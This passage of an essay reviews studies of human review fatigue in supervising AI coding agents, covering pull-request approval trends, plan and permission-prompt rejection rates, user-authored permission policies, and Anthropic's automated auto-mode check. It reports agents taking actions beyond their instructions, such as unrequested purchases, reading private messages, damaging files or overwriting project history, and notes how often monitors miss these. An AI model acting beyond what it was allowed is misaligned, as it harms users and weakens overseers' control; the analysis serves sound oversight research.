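Three months later, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, re-examined the same reviews to see whether the comments themselves had deteriorated. They measured 10,104 inline comments in four ways: how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often a comment referred to specific code, and whether it asked for something the code's author could act on. None of these measures declined as reviewers gained experience. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

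The comments did not become shorter or vaguer, which suggests that reviewers who still commented did so with as much care as before. But this result can't show how often reviewers read what they approved, because someone who approves without reading usually leaves no comment, and so the comments come mostly from reviews in which people did read.

The researchers did find a change when they used a model that converts each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A person's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than chance would produce, but each person's comments changed in a different direction. This may just be because people were reviewing different parts of the project by then. A classifier that used this measure to tell early comments from late ones scored 0.74, only slightly better than the 0.71 from always guessing "late", so the measure is of little use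 for detecting fatigue early. Where changes in wording and approvals were related, the approvals changed first.

Yu and colleagues also describe the comparison with human code more cautiously in the September follow-up. The June paper reports that approval of human pull requests declined, while the follow-up reports no clear direction. The later description seems safer because the lowest figure, for July, is based on only 207 reviews. Under either description, approval rose for agents' pull requests but not for people's.

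Improvements in the agents could produce the same pattern, and all the main agents received updates during those seven months. If their code got better, reviewers would approve more of it, request fewer changes and comment less, while treating human code the same as before. The researchers point out that pull requests didn't get smaller over the period, but size doesn't measure quality. They also found similar increases in approval for Codex, Copilot and Devin among people who reviewed more than one agent, which could mean that the reviewers changed or, equally, that all three agents improved.

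Yu and colleagues' strongest reply is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. They fitted a model for 343 reviewers with both the number of earlier reviews and the date, and on average only the number of reviews mattered. If agents were improving for everyone, the date should have mattered too. This is evidence for a change tied to the individual reviewer, but it is fragile. Each reviewer's count rises along with the date, and half of the reviewers wrote 17 reviews or fewer, which is little data for separating the two effects.

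A change tied to the reviewer may also have a cause other than habituation. The person reviewing an agent's pull request may have assigned the task. After 30 attempts, she knows which jobs the agent does well and how to describe them, and she may have written down the project's conventions for it. Her approvals would then rise with experience because the pull requests are better, even if she reviews them as carefully as before. Neither paper tests this explanation.

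The typical wait between a pull request being opened and being reviewed grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. The researchers suggest that requests sat in the queue for longer and reviewers spent less time inspecting them. But the figure combines queueing and reading time, so reading time could have gone up or down, and agents may have begun to submit more work overnight. Across reviewers, a longer wait wasn't clearly associated with more approvals. To test whether volume causes fatigue, researchers would want to know how many reviews a person had done that day, and whether the tenth got less attention than the first.

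Most importantly, nobody measured the quality of the approved code, a gap both papers acknowledge. Researchers could track what share of merged pull requests later had to be reverted or repaired. That share should rise with a reviewer's experience if reviewers were getting careless, and fall or stay flat if the agents were improving or reviewers were learning to direct them. Without such data, it is fair to conclude only that people were modestly more likely to approve agents' code the more of it they had reviewed, and that habituation is one of several plausible reasons.

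### Whether plans escape the pattern

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That may well be true, but a rejection means something different in each case. Users who want to add one requirement will often reject the plan and ask for a new version, which is an ordinary part of co-planning. Rejecting a command holds up work they want finished.

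A plan also gives users much more to object to than a single command does. If each of 16 steps had the same 3% chance of drawing an objection as a command, and one objection were enough to send the plan back, users would reject 39% of plans. Steps and commands aren't really equivalent, since a step such as "write the export function" contains more choices than a command that lists some files. Still, users could reject plans 13 times as often as commands without being any more critical of each item.

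How often people see plans probably matters as well. In the SWE-chat sessions, only about one tool call in a thousand submitted a plan for approval, so even heavy users have had far less opportunity to get used to plans than to permission prompts. Each plan is also about a different task, whereas repeated requests to run the tests look the same. If repetition causes review fatigue, plans should cause relatively little of it for now.

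Users also have a more immediate reason to read plans than permission prompts, because a bad plan can waste an hour of the agent's work and leave them with a large diff they don't want. Most permission prompts have almost no consequences, and the rare one that matters looks much like the others.

Length has the opposite effect. A command fits on one line, but a plan can run to several pages, and most of the practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* skimmed their plans or limited their reading time. A person could skim a plan, reject it over a library she dislikes on the first page, and count among the 39% without ever seeing the false assumption on the third.

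People reject plans less often in some other products. Atlassian's engineers approved 82% of HULA's plans, and most early users of Gemini's research agent just pressed "start". The products differ in too many ways to say why, but people evidently don't always challenge a plan when they're shown one. If agents began to propose a plan for every small request, plans would become as frequent and routine as the prompts are now. We would then expect habituation to reduce rejections, even if the plans were no better. The logs to check this must already exist. A study could compare how each user responds to their first 20 plans and to their hundredth, ideally with a few planted errors.

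### Fewer prompts

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, one remedy is to show fewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested two ways of reducing prompts with 113 people who don't work in software. Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

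One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

| | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
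| Every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Cutting the prompts almost in half didn't make people block more actions. Eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so this isn't a good test of fatigue. The result does show that people approve unwanted actions for other reasons. In the group that saw every prompt, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, presumably because it seemed helpful. They were entitled to approve the call, and Yan counts such approvals as failures only because the original task didn't include those actions.

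The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. They felt just as much in control as the others. It is unclear why they approved more. Part of this group was recruited later, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

Participants in all three groups still did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The tasks and people are too different for a direct comparison, but Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient, whereas a shell command is often much less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of these. In 80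 the user had let actions through without looking, often by switching prompts off, and in 31 the user couldn't tell from the prompt what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine even if the script is harmful.

One proposed solution is a file system that holds all the agent's changes in a separate area until the user has seen them. It asks for permission only when a program tries to reach sensitive files, and the prompt names the file instead of the command. On 112 simple tasks, this reduced the number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

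Zhong and colleagues measured this with an automated program that accepted every prompt, so they don't know whether people would read the remaining prompts more carefully. The design also replaces many small decisions with one large review at the end, where length becomes a problem. In the three cases the agent got wrong, the user would have had to notice that a deletion or an overwritten settings file wasn't a normal part of the job.

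A tool can also show fewer approval prompts by learning from what the user has approved before. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. If our developer clicks "allow" 40 times because she is in a hurry, a tool that turns those clicks into a standing rule will keep allowing the same actions even when she has time to review them.

### Rotating reviewers and automating the check

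Yu and colleagues propose three measures for reviewing agents' pull requests, though they tested none of them. Reviewers would rotate so that no one handles too many. A long run of approvals by one person would prompt a second look, and a display would show reviewers their own approval rate next to the defects found later.

Rotating reviewers should help if each person reviews less carefully after doing many similar reviews. But if everyone on the team reviews agents' code, rotation only delays the decline, and if the whole team has too much code to review, it redistributes the work without reducing it. Someone new to a part of the project will also miss things that the usual reviewer would see. Showing reviewers the defects later found in changes they approved looks more promising, since it would help under any of the three explanations. Reviewers would learn whether the changes they approved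 keep breaking, and those whose changes hold up could justifiably relax.

Anthropic's auto mode uses an automated check, which doesn't tire as a human reviewer does. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no check. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, a model reviews the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could sway it towards a bad decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. Anthropic reports that, on 10,000 real actions by its staff, the two passes together blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

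The automated check in Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The 52 cases also include actions that an employee had refused, so attentive people do catch some of what an automated check lets through. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

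The later post also reports that, among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and because the figures cover only flagged sessions, the auto mode share would look too low if the system flagged those sessions more readily for minor things. Anthropic also had the research firm Apollo attack the check with synthetic cases, and the share the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements.

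The case for automating approval of routine commands is strong, because the people approving them hardly read them. A developer about to change a live payment system should still read the command herself, and she may read it more carefully if it is the only prompt she has seen that day. That would be consistent with habituation, but nobody has yet run the command test on people who see one prompt a day.
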